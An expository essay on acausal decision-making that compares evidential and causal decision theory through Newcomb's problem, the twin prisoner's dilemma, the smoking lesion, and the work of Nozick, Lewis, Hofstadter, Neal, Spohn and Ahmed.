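# Acausal Decision-Making and Reflectively Consistent Agents

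## The two puzzles behind the dispute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from each of its options. In most decisions, the agent only needs to consider the effects of its choice, as when someone takes an umbrella to stay dry. Acausal decision-making means also giving weight to facts that the choice cannot causally influence but that are correlated with it, such as what a distant copy of the agent decides or what someone predicted the agent would do. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should choose this way, while others consider it a clear mistake. Both sides argue largely from two puzzles, Newcomb's problem and a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy of oneself.

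### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, thought up the first puzzle around 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended". Nozick wrote about the puzzle in his dissertation and then, in 1969, published "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the essay that began the literature on the problem.

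An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nozick added that the box also stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this, and nothing the agent does now will change what the box contains.

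| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Taking both is therefore the dominant option, meaning that it does better in every state, and it seems foolish to turn down a dominant option. But almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, and almost everyone who takes both gets $1,000, so taking both also seems foolish.

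Martin Gardner described the puzzle to the readers of *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick agreed to go through their letters. In Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reported on the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve it. Of these readers, 89 would take one box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed some way of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Professional philosophers leaned slightly the other way in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% choosing both boxes and 31.2% choosing one.

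### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each decide, once, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs used from here on are these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| You defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both defect for that reason, each gets 0, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. Between strangers this result is sad but not very puzzling, since neither has reason to connect the other's choice with their own.

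The twin prisoner's dilemma is the same game played against an exact or near copy of oneself, and both players know this. The players are very unlikely to choose differently, and if the copy is exact and in the same situation, they cannot. In the remaining outcomes, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. But the copy is in another room, and no signal passes between the rooms. Whatever the copy does, defecting still gives a player 1 more than cooperating.

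### How choices can be correlated

Two choices are correlated if learning one changes the probability of the other, though neither causes the other. This kind of correlation is ordinary. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the first toss doesn't affect the second.

Often the explanation is a common cause. Nozick imagined a person whose father is one of two men. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also inclines its carriers toward scholarship. The person is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball. Choosing graduate school would be evidence of carrying the gene, and so of an early death, but it would not change the person's genes. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, and much of the later argument is about whether one-boxing is the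 same mistake.

A prediction can also tie a choice to something outside the agent's reach. If the predictor examines the agent's brain the night before, for example, the state of that brain leads to both the forecast and the choice. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the forecast need not come before the choice, and that nobody needs to believe it or even make it. The million only has to depend on some process that the agent cannot affect and whose result could warrant a prediction. Lewis's model case is simulation, in which someone builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the predicament and sees what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model or a pattern of bits in a computer.

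Finally, two agents may be running the same procedure. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives the example of a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13 (reprinted in Hofstadter (1985), *Sanity and Survival*). Neither child affects the other, but either could work out the other's answer by doing the division. The clearest example involving choices is in Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past*, where a deterministic AI system plays a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself, a large distance away. The philosopher John Leslie had earlier imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe, who would throw a stone if and only if Leslie did. Leslie (1991) proposed the word "quasi-causing" for what one does to a double's actions by acting oneself.

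### Two formulas for expected utility

The standard advice in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This advice is incomplete without specifying which probabilities to use. Let u(A, S) be the utility of doing act A when the world is in state S.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should pick the act that, once you learn you have done it, gives the best expectation. It weights each state by its probability given the act:

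V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should pick the act whose effects you expect to be best. It admits only states that the act cannot affect, and weights each by its unconditional probability:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

The letters V and U come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's value as news from how effectively it attains goals, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. CDT has several formulations, which all give the same answer to Newcomb's problem. The one above follows Lewis.

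An ordinary case shows that the causal formula accounts for what acts do, even though it may appear not to. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. By the evidential formula, studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

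The causal formula cannot use "pass" and "fail" as its states, because studying affects whether she passes. It can use "she would pass either way", "she would pass only if she studied" and "she would fail either way". If studying never causes a failure, the student's figures give these states probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the two totals are again 0.1 and −0.6. The two rules can give different results only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

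### Working Newcomb's problem both ways

Let R be the probability that the predictor has forecast correctly, whichever choice the agent makes, and let utility be proportional to money. An EDT agent computes:

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R

For an EDT agent, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000 × R is more than 1,001,000, which means R exceeds 0.5005. At R = 0.95, the figure in Schwarz's textbook, the expected payoffs are $950,000 for one box and $51,000 for two. Such an agent will therefore leave the $1,000 behind even if the predictor is only very slightly better than a coin toss.

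A CDT agent starts from the fact that the box is already full or already empty. Let q be the agent's probability that it is full:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of q. R does not appear, so raising the predictor's accuracy to 100% makes no difference. The CDT agent need not be mistaken about how much it will receive. Nozick remarked in Gardner's column that defenders of two-boxing fully expect to end up with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

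The states could instead be "the forecast is correct" and "the forecast is wrong". Neither option would then dominate, because one-boxing pays more if the forecast is correct and two-boxing pays more if it is wrong. CDT rules these states out because the agent's choice affects them. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the forecast correct and taking both makes it wrong. The dominance argument therefore depends on a prior decision about how to divide up the possibilities, and CDT uses causation to make that decision.

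### One problem or two

Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. Suppose each of two prisoners may take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each prisoner does better by taking the thousand whatever the other does, yet both are richer if both leave it than if both take it. It is also a Newcomb problem for each prisoner, with the other prisoner as the replica whose behaviour determines whether he gets the million. The other prisoner may be a poor replica, but the threshold of 0.5005 is so low that a poor replica may be good enough.

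In Lewis's general form of the threshold, EDT and CDT disagree when the average reliability of the predictive process is above (1 + r) / 2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the payoff table given earlier, the other player's cooperation is worth 2 to you and your own defection is worth 1, so r is one half and the threshold is 0.75. A direct calculation gives the same threshold. If the other player matches your choice with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p − 1 to an EDT agent and defecting is worth 2 − 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above 0.75. For a CDT agent, defecting is better by 1 at any p.

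The word "average" in Lewis's formula matters because an agent can predict a stranger's move fairly well even when its own choice is no evidence about that move. An agent who is sure that 90% of people defect, whatever it does, expects a stranger to match its choice with probability 0.9 if it defects and 0.1 if it cooperates. The average is 0.5, which means the choices are uncorrelated, so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. An EDT agent will cooperate only if its own choice changes its estimate of what the other player will do.

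Lewis was a two-boxer, so he thought one should defect however similar one's partner is. But either side can use his identification of the two problems, and it made Newcomb's problem harder to dismiss as science fiction, because prisoner's dilemmas are common. Not everyone accepts that the two problems are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who find significant differences between them.

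### Superrationality and the vocabulary that followed

Hofstadter took a different approach to the prisoner's dilemma in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. He used the term "superrationality" for the idea that rational players in the same position will choose alike and should choose with that in mind. As in arithmetic, if reasoning gives an answer, every ideal reasoner will reach it, so either all of them cooperate or all of them defect, and each does better if all cooperate. The players don't have to be copies of one another, as long as they are all rational and know it. Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty friends by post, and the results surprised him. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he replied to those who suspected magic that "whatever I do, so will everyone else do" expresses a faith that reasoning is universal and involves no "mystical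 kind of causality".

People who choose alike can still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's games, the Platonia dilemma, twenty people who cannot communicate may each send a telegram, and if exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none of them does. The best shared rule is for each person to send with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins.

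The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher extended the idea in *Good and Real* (2006), treating the two puzzles together as part of an account of how genuine choice can exist in a deterministic universe. Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* summarizes the thesis that it can make sense to act for the sake of something one's action cannot cause, provided it would be the case if one acted that way. Drescher acknowledged that the talk offered no precise theory of this "would be" relation, and that it was an open question whether the argument holds when the players are only somewhat rational.

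One of the cases in the talk shows why later writers came to evaluate policies. A policy is a plan for what to do in each situation one might face. In this case, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million in the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. An agent whose policy is to take both boxes on seeing the million will never see it if the predictor is right.

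From 2009 much of the work moved online, mainly to the forum LessWrong. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) there that year. Under UDT, you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Eliezer Yudkowsky was already discussing timeless decision theory on the forum, though the full paper dates from 2010. That theory was a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT), under which you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

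These writers cared a great deal about reflective consistency. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent who used it to choose a decision rule would choose that same rule. CDT looks vulnerable here, because a causal agent who expects to meet predictors has a causal reason to become a one-boxer in advance.

Acausal trade, which also came out of these discussions, is an exchange between parties that have no contact. Each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other does the same for it. This requires more of the parties than the twin prisoner's dilemma does, because they may want quite different things and each may have to infer that the other exists.

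## The causal view, on which only effects count

Causal decision theorists accept that choices can be correlated. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), both camps agree that one-boxing is evidence that the million is in the box, but they disagree about whether that evidence should affect the choice. On the causal view, taking one box is good news about something already settled, and a rational agent tries to bring about good outcomes rather than signs of them.

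### The dominance argument

With the payoffs given earlier, the argument for defecting against a twin goes as follows.

1. The twin either cooperates or defects, and nothing you do affects which.
2. If the twin cooperates, you get 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating.
3. If the twin defects, you get 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating.
4. So you gain 1 by defecting, whatever the twin does.
5. You should therefore defect, even though you don't know what the twin does.

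The first step is essential because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a student could otherwise use the same pattern of argument to conclude that studying for an exam is wasted effort, even though studying affects the result. Your choice, by contrast, has no influence on the twin's, whether the twin chooses before you, after you or at the same moment.

Nozick's 1969 essay illustrates the last step with a friend who stands behind Newcomb's boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but you know they would want you to take both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty. It seems odd to ignore the advice a better-informed friend would give.

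One might object that an exact copy never chooses differently from the original, so step 4 relies on outcomes that cannot occur. Some theorists say the same of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where the choice seems to be between a million and a thousand. The causal reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Howard Sobel, is that a one-boxer who was certain to get the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. Likewise, a cooperator who got 1 would have got 2 by defecting, because the twin's move would have stayed the same. Anyone who rejects the dominance argument has to deny this claim about what would have happened, or deny that it matters.

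Gibbard and Harper built their version of CDT on conditionals of this kind. Following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, they replaced the probability of a state given an act with the probability that the state would hold if the agent performed the act. "If I cooperated, my twin would cooperate" then has the same probability as "my twin will cooperate". The method has trouble with chancy events, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Lewis avoided this by defining each state as a "dependency hypothesis", a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. These are the states in the causal formula given earlier.

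Decision theorists often justify a formula for expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility as the formula defines it. Richard Jeffrey gave such a theorem for EDT in 1965. In 1999 James Joyce proved a very general one that yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula. Evidentialists therefore can't object that CDT lacks such a foundation, although the theorem doesn't favour CDT over EDT.

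According to causal theorists, the evidence your choice gives you does not change what you should do. As you lean toward defecting, your probability that the twin will cooperate falls. By the end you may expect to get 0, but defecting is still better than cooperating by 1. On this view you have no acausal control over the twin and only learn what it is probably like.

### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

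One-boxers ask two-boxers why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich, since nearly all the millionaires in Newcomb's problem are one-boxers. Lewis took the question, "why ain'cha rich?", as the title of a 1981 paper. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, sums up the standard answer as "what can we do, if irrationality is rewarded?" On this view, the predictor has decided to enrich people who will choose badly, and a rational person who meets such a predictor is unlucky.

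An example makes this answer more convincing. Suppose 500 one-boxers and 500 two-boxers each face a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000. But 450 one-boxers had a full box, compared with only 50 two-boxers. Among those with a full box, the two-boxers left with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the same is true among those with an empty box. The two-boxers are poorer on average because most of them had an empty box, and they could do nothing about that by the time they chose.

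A causal agent who expects to meet the predictor still has a reason to acquire a disposition to one-box in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a position on which it is rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. On this view, two-boxing is the right act in the circumstances, but a maximally rational agent would have prepared properly and would end up one-boxing. A causal agent who could rewrite its own decision rule would therefore have reason to do so, and the rule it would adopt is called Son-of-CDT.

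Someone who first hears of the predictor after the boxes are full had no chance to prepare, so this concession does little to weaken the causal theorist's position in the usual version of the puzzle. It weakens the position more if agents can foresee such problems. Spohn had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find the standard answer "self-pitying" and looked for a way to justify taking one box without giving up CDT.

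### A predictor that someone could build

A nearly infallible predictor is hard to assess when nobody explains how it works. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026), a statistician at the University of Toronto, tries to remove this difficulty by describing a version of Newcomb's problem that needs no future technology. Neal was responding to philosophers who doubted this was possible. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, had called the problem science fiction, and Bermúdez had challenged others to produce a fully described case.

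Neal's predictor sorts people into categories, perhaps by combining place of birth, height, brain volume and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It then needs to know how often people in each category take one box. Asking them is unreliable, because people often act differently when the money is real. So the predictor tells a sample of people that they face a predictor with accuracy R, fakes the evidence for this and watches what they do. If their choices are less predictable than that, it starts again with new people and a lower R. Eventually it should find an R that it can both announce and achieve.

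In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses each category's majority choice, it predicts correctly for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates at 77% by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. This is far above the threshold of 50.05%, so the predictor needs only crude information to exceed it.

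The harder requirement is that participants believe the advertised accuracy applies to them. If you know your category and what the predictor does with it, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, and even an EDT agent will take both. The predictor can prevent this by using traits that people don't know about themselves, such as gene variants. Neal also calculated what a participant who knows her own category should believe when the advertised accuracy is 0.7. If the two categories are equally common and she has no idea how they differ, she should still put the chance of a correct prediction at 0.7. If her category contains only 20% of the population, the figure falls to about 0.63, and if she has strong prior opinions about the categories, it can fall below 0.3. Neal accepts that whether real participants would meet the requirement is an empirical question, but he thinks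 it is enough that we can easily imagine them doing so.

A 1992 experiment gives some support. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, and only about a dollar was at stake. A simple rule based on the earlier answers, though, would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since the rule was chosen to fit the same 40 people.

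Neal argues for taking both boxes by imagining a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and you don't know how. It may have church membership lists or know everyone's bowling scores. Neal thinks that if you learned exactly which influences link your choice to the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes. This holds for every possible set of influences, so you should take both even without knowing which set is the true one. He thinks people miss this because they can't picture so many possible causes at once.

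Ahmed replies to arguments of this form that your act is evidence about the box before you learn the cause but not afterwards, so you face two different problems and may rationally choose differently in them. He says that assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT. I think this reply is fair, and Neal's town example will not persuade a convinced evidentialist. But Neal does establish that the disagreement can't be attributed to the strangeness of the predictor.

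### One prediction for everybody

Neal's "impersonal" variant removes individual predictions. Let q be the share of some population who would take one box. The predictor measures q and puts the million in everyone's opaque box if q is above one half and in nobody's if q is below. Participants know only that q is either R or 1 − R.

Suppose R is 0.8, you think the two possibilities equally likely, and you see yourself as a typical member of the population. If you take one box, Bayes' rule gives the probability that most others do too:

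(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, taking both boxes makes it 80% likely that the boxes are empty. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, as in the original problem, and a CDT agent takes both.

But here the two-boxers within a population are always richer than the one-boxers, because either everyone's opaque box contains the million or no one's does, and two-boxers get an extra $1,000. One-boxers still expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor, because each group takes its own choice as a sign of what the majority does. An evidentialist could instead compare populations and find that people in one-boxing populations do better. Neal replies that you don't choose which population you belong to.

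### Prisoners and voters

Neal thinks an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is more like the impersonal variant than like Newcomb's problem. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1 million. At the last minute, each can cancel the payment she arranged and send $1,000 to herself instead. Lewis would treat Sue as a rough replica of Alice. Neal objects that Sue is an equally good replica of any other embezzler of the same type, so nobody has made a prediction about Alice in particular.

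Alice's choice can still be evidence about Sue, because Alice learns something from it about how embezzlers in general behave. She learns more from it when she knows little about them already. Neal calculates that an EDT agent in her position should cooperate unless her prior knowledge is equivalent to having watched about 1,000 embezzlers split evenly between cooperating and defecting.

That result depends heavily on the prize being a thousand times the temptation. Suppose the same model uses the earlier payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an EDT agent starts out thinking every rate of cooperation equally likely. Cooperating would raise her probability that the other player cooperates from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. The average reliability is then 2/3, below the threshold of 0.75, so she defects as well. Belonging to the same broad group as the other player may be too weak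 a link to change even an evidentialist's choice.

Neal thinks Alice should defect however strongly the two women's choices are correlated. If embezzlers from one population meet in random pairs, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than the defectors. Cooperators could do better than defectors if there were several populations with different habits and people met only members of their own, but Alice can't change which population she comes from. Neal suspects that people who dislike this conclusion are having a moral reaction. In the puzzle, neither woman cares at all about the other, and few people can really think that way.

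He treats voting similarly. Suppose you favour a referendum that passes only if more than half of those eligible vote yes. Your vote will almost certainly not change the result, but your decision to vote is evidence that people like you are voting. An EDT agent may vote for that reason, while a CDT agent with purely selfish aims stays at home. Neal cites work by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showing that an altruist, by contrast, can have a good causal reason to vote even in a huge electorate. The chance of deciding the result shrinks as the number of voters grows, but the number of people who benefit grows in proportion.

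Another of Neal's examples is meant as an objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). A liberal voter is conscientious, but most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks her decision is evidence about whether other conscientious people will vote, but not about anyone else. Under EDT she should stay at home, because voting would be evidence that her opponents are turning out. This seems a bizarre reason not to vote, although an evidentialist could accept it as the right conclusion from unusual beliefs.

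### Perhaps you are the simulation

So far Neal has considered predictors that are only fairly good. To be right 99.99% of the time, he argues, a predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. A person's choice might depend on whether some memory surfaces or a pencil breaks during a calculation, and no set of categories would capture that. This is his judgement about human minds, not a proof. He also doubts that such a simulation could be perfect.

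If it is possible, and if a detailed simulation of a mind is itself conscious, then you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. Neal gives each a probability of one half. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. The causal advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

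This is an ordinary CDT calculation, and dominance no longer applies, because the better option depends on which participant you are. Lewis gave simulation as the model case of prediction, but Neal remarks that Lewis did not consider that the person deliberating might be the replica.

The argument needs two assumptions. The first is functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. If the simulation had no experiences, you would know that you were not the simulation, and Neal would recommend taking both boxes. The second assumption is that the simulated you wants the real you to be rich. A simulation that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain either way, so you would choose as if you were real and again take both. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a being that can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real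 person.

He also considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority. A participant does best by taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain is trivial, but it shows that in this argument, you and your simulations are separate agents with their own effects, rather than one person who must always act alike.

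Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every case, which is to take two boxes against a predictor who uses statistics and one against a predictor who simulates you. But a predictor could perhaps model your reasoning closely enough to be very accurate without creating anything conscious, and Neal admits that we understand too little about consciousness to rule this out. Someone following CDT would still take both boxes against such a predictor and almost certainly leave with $1,000.

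### Spohn's case for one box

Spohn reaches one-boxing without simulations. He starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and whether you actually drink it doesn't affect the payment. At noon you will have no reason to drink it, and since you know this now, it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

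Spohn thinks the usual model leaves out the agent's own decision. He adds the "decision situation", the state of belief and desire that leads to an intention, and calls a model "reflexive" when it includes this state as a cause of the action. In the toxin puzzle, the decision situation has two effects, the scanner reading and the drinking. If you decide tonight to drink, you cause both, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. So you should decide to drink and then do it without reconsidering.

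He then models Newcomb's problem in the same way. Your decision situation causes both your choice and the prediction, because the predictor can detect what you have decided. If the model leaves out the decision situation, the prediction seems to depend directly on your later choice, which would be backward causation. When the model includes it, every cause comes before its effect. Deciding to take one box brings about the million, so a causal theorist should decide that way.

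Spohn doesn't accept that evidence in general should guide choice. If the common cause were something earlier than the decision, such as a gene that influenced both the decision and the prediction, he would still take both boxes. Ellery Eells had modelled Newcomb's problem this way. On his account, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she has no reason to leave the thousand behind. The two philosophers disagree about whether the decision comes early enough for the predictor to detect it.

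Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to one-boxing all along, even if you first hear of the problem when standing in front of the boxes. You merely discover the commitment when you deliberate, just as you believed that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. Most people would say that no such commitment existed beforehand, and Spohn admits that his suggestion "may be the weak part" of his account. He also argues that an agent can't foresee deciding the same matter twice, because someone who expects to decide again hasn't yet decided.

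Neal objects that people can and do change their minds. His version of the problem guarantees plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled. If a participant can still change her mind then, doing so gains her $1,000 and can't empty the box. Spohn could reply that a person who would change her mind was never truly committed, and that the predictor would have noticed. That may well be true, but it is a reason to have been a different sort of person before the prediction, which the standard causal reply already granted. Neal's objection therefore succeeds against Spohn's treatment of Newcomb's problem. It has less force in the toxin puzzle, where you know in time that the scientist wants a decision by midnight.

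### Agents beyond your reach

Even if Spohn were right about Newcomb's problem, his argument would not extend to a distant twin. He says that it depends entirely on the possibility that a decision has effects other than the action, such as signs that a predictor can read. No signal can reach the distant twin, so the twin doesn't respond to any such signs. Whatever made you and the twin alike happened before either of you decided, and Spohn himself holds that a common cause of that kind gives you no reason to cooperate.

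Being unsure which twin you are also gives you no causal reason to cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation's choice determines what goes in the real participant's box, but here defecting raises your own payoff by 1 whichever twin you are. A causal agent would cooperate if she cared about the other player's payoff as much as her own, because cooperating lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. That would be ordinary altruism, and it would apply equally to a stranger who was nothing like her.

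The same reasoning applies to agents in parts of the universe we will never observe. A causal theorist can accept that they exist, that many of them think as she does, and that her choices are good evidence about theirs. If she might be a simulation run by one of them, her choice could affect them, and she should take that into account. Otherwise, their similarity to her gives her no reason to act, however many there are.

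## The evidential view, on which what a choice indicates also counts

A causal decision theorist who has just defected against her twin expects that the twin defected too, and she will bet on it at fair odds. She treats her choice as evidence for every purpose except making that choice. Evidential decision theorists think this exception needs a justification that the causal theorist doesn't have.

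### Using every probability one has

In Leonard Savage's decision theory, which most economists use, an agent assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to her own acts. Richard Jeffrey dropped this restriction. In *The Logic of Decision* he treated both acts and states as propositions, so an agent can ask how likely she is to cooperate, and how likely any state is if she does. Huttegger notes that Lewis's causal theory accepts all of this and differs only in how it evaluates acts.

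*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) summarizes the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. The causal theorist argues that an act under her direct control shouldn't change her beliefs about things it cannot affect. The evidentialist replies that if she is more likely to perform the act in some states than in others, performing it is evidence about which state she is in, whether or not it affects that state.

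Unlike a causal theorist, an evidentialist also doesn't need beliefs about causation to divide up the possibilities. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the evidential formula gives each choice the same total whether the states are "the twin cooperates" and "the twin defects" or "the twin does what I do" and "the twin does the opposite".

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT at length. In a review of the book, Weirich (2015) describes its question as whether rational choice aims for good effects or good news. Ahmed thinks only the news matters. He holds that EDT is preferable unless someone can show that CDT gives better advice.

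Evidentialists' common argument that one-boxers end up richer on average is weaker than it looks, even apart from the causal reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that, for almost any two decision theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases. He also describes a series of choices in which an EDT agent predictably does worse than a CDT agent. The evidential view therefore has to rest mainly on the claim that an agent shouldn't ignore what she knows.

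### How alike the twin has to be

With the payoffs given earlier, an EDT agent cooperates with a twin only if the probability p that their choices match is above 0.75. At p = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. At p = 0.6, cooperating is worth 0.2 and defecting 0.8, so the EDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would.

Using a single p assumes that cooperating and defecting are equally informative, which need not be true. Let a be the probability that the twin cooperates if you do, and b the probability that it cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is then worth 2a − 1 and defecting is worth 2b, so you should cooperate only if a − b is greater than one half. (If a is p and b is 1 − p, this is the same threshold of 0.75.)

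The gap between a and b matters more than how cooperative the twin is. Suppose the twin cooperates with probability a = 0.95 if you cooperate and b = 0.6 if you defect. Cooperating then has an expected value of 0.9 and defecting 1.2, so an EDT agent defects even though the twin is likely to cooperate either way.

In defending EDT, Ahmed accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems, according to Schwarz's blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which discusses a chapter of Ahmed's book. Neither cooperating nor defecting is obviously wrong in these versions, so they don't refute either theory. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for cases where its answer is plainly wrong.

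### The smoking lesion

The best-known case is the smoking lesion. Imagine that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and smokers get cancer more often only because a gene causes both smoking and cancer. You would slightly prefer to smoke, but you care far more about not getting cancer. Should you smoke?

Suppose smoking is worth 1 to you and cancer is worth −100, and that 30% of smokers get cancer but only 10% of non-smokers do. If you put these frequencies directly into the evidential formula, smoking is worth 1 − 30 = −29 and not smoking is worth −10, so under EDT it seems you should not smoke. But you either have the gene or you don't, and in both cases smoking leaves you better off by 1. Almost everyone agrees that you should smoke. Giving it up would avoid a sign of the disease without making the disease less likely, like choosing baseball over graduate school in Nozick's example.

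Since smoking causes cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. If someone hands you a kitten, petting it would be nice, but it would be evidence that you have the parasite.

The usual evidentialist reply is the "tickle defence". The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a strong desire for cigarettes. If so, you can tell before you decide whether you have this desire, and therefore whether you probably have the gene. Once you have taken this into account, smoking is no further evidence about the gene. Your probability of cancer is then the same whether or not you smoke, so an EDT agent smokes. The 30% and 10% figures are correct for the population, but not for someone who knows her own desires.

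Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls EDT "naive" when it uses such frequencies uncritically. A sophisticated evidentialist holds fixed the source of the misleading correlation, in this case the gene or the desire that reveals it. A causal theorist would say the evidentialist is imitating causal reasoning without admitting it.

The defence assumes that the gene works through desires and that you know what your desires are. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke. Ahmed replies that in that case you are really choosing whether to try to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene.

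Schwarz is more worried about self-knowledge. An agent can choose whatever is best by her own beliefs and desires without knowing what they are, as people often act on motives they don't recognize. He imagines a gene that creates an overwhelming desire to smoke, so that its carriers prefer smoking with cancer to abstaining without it. You don't have the gene, but you can't tell. No carrier would abstain, so abstaining would be excellent news because it would indicate that you lack the gene. An EDT agent therefore abstains, but gains nothing by it.

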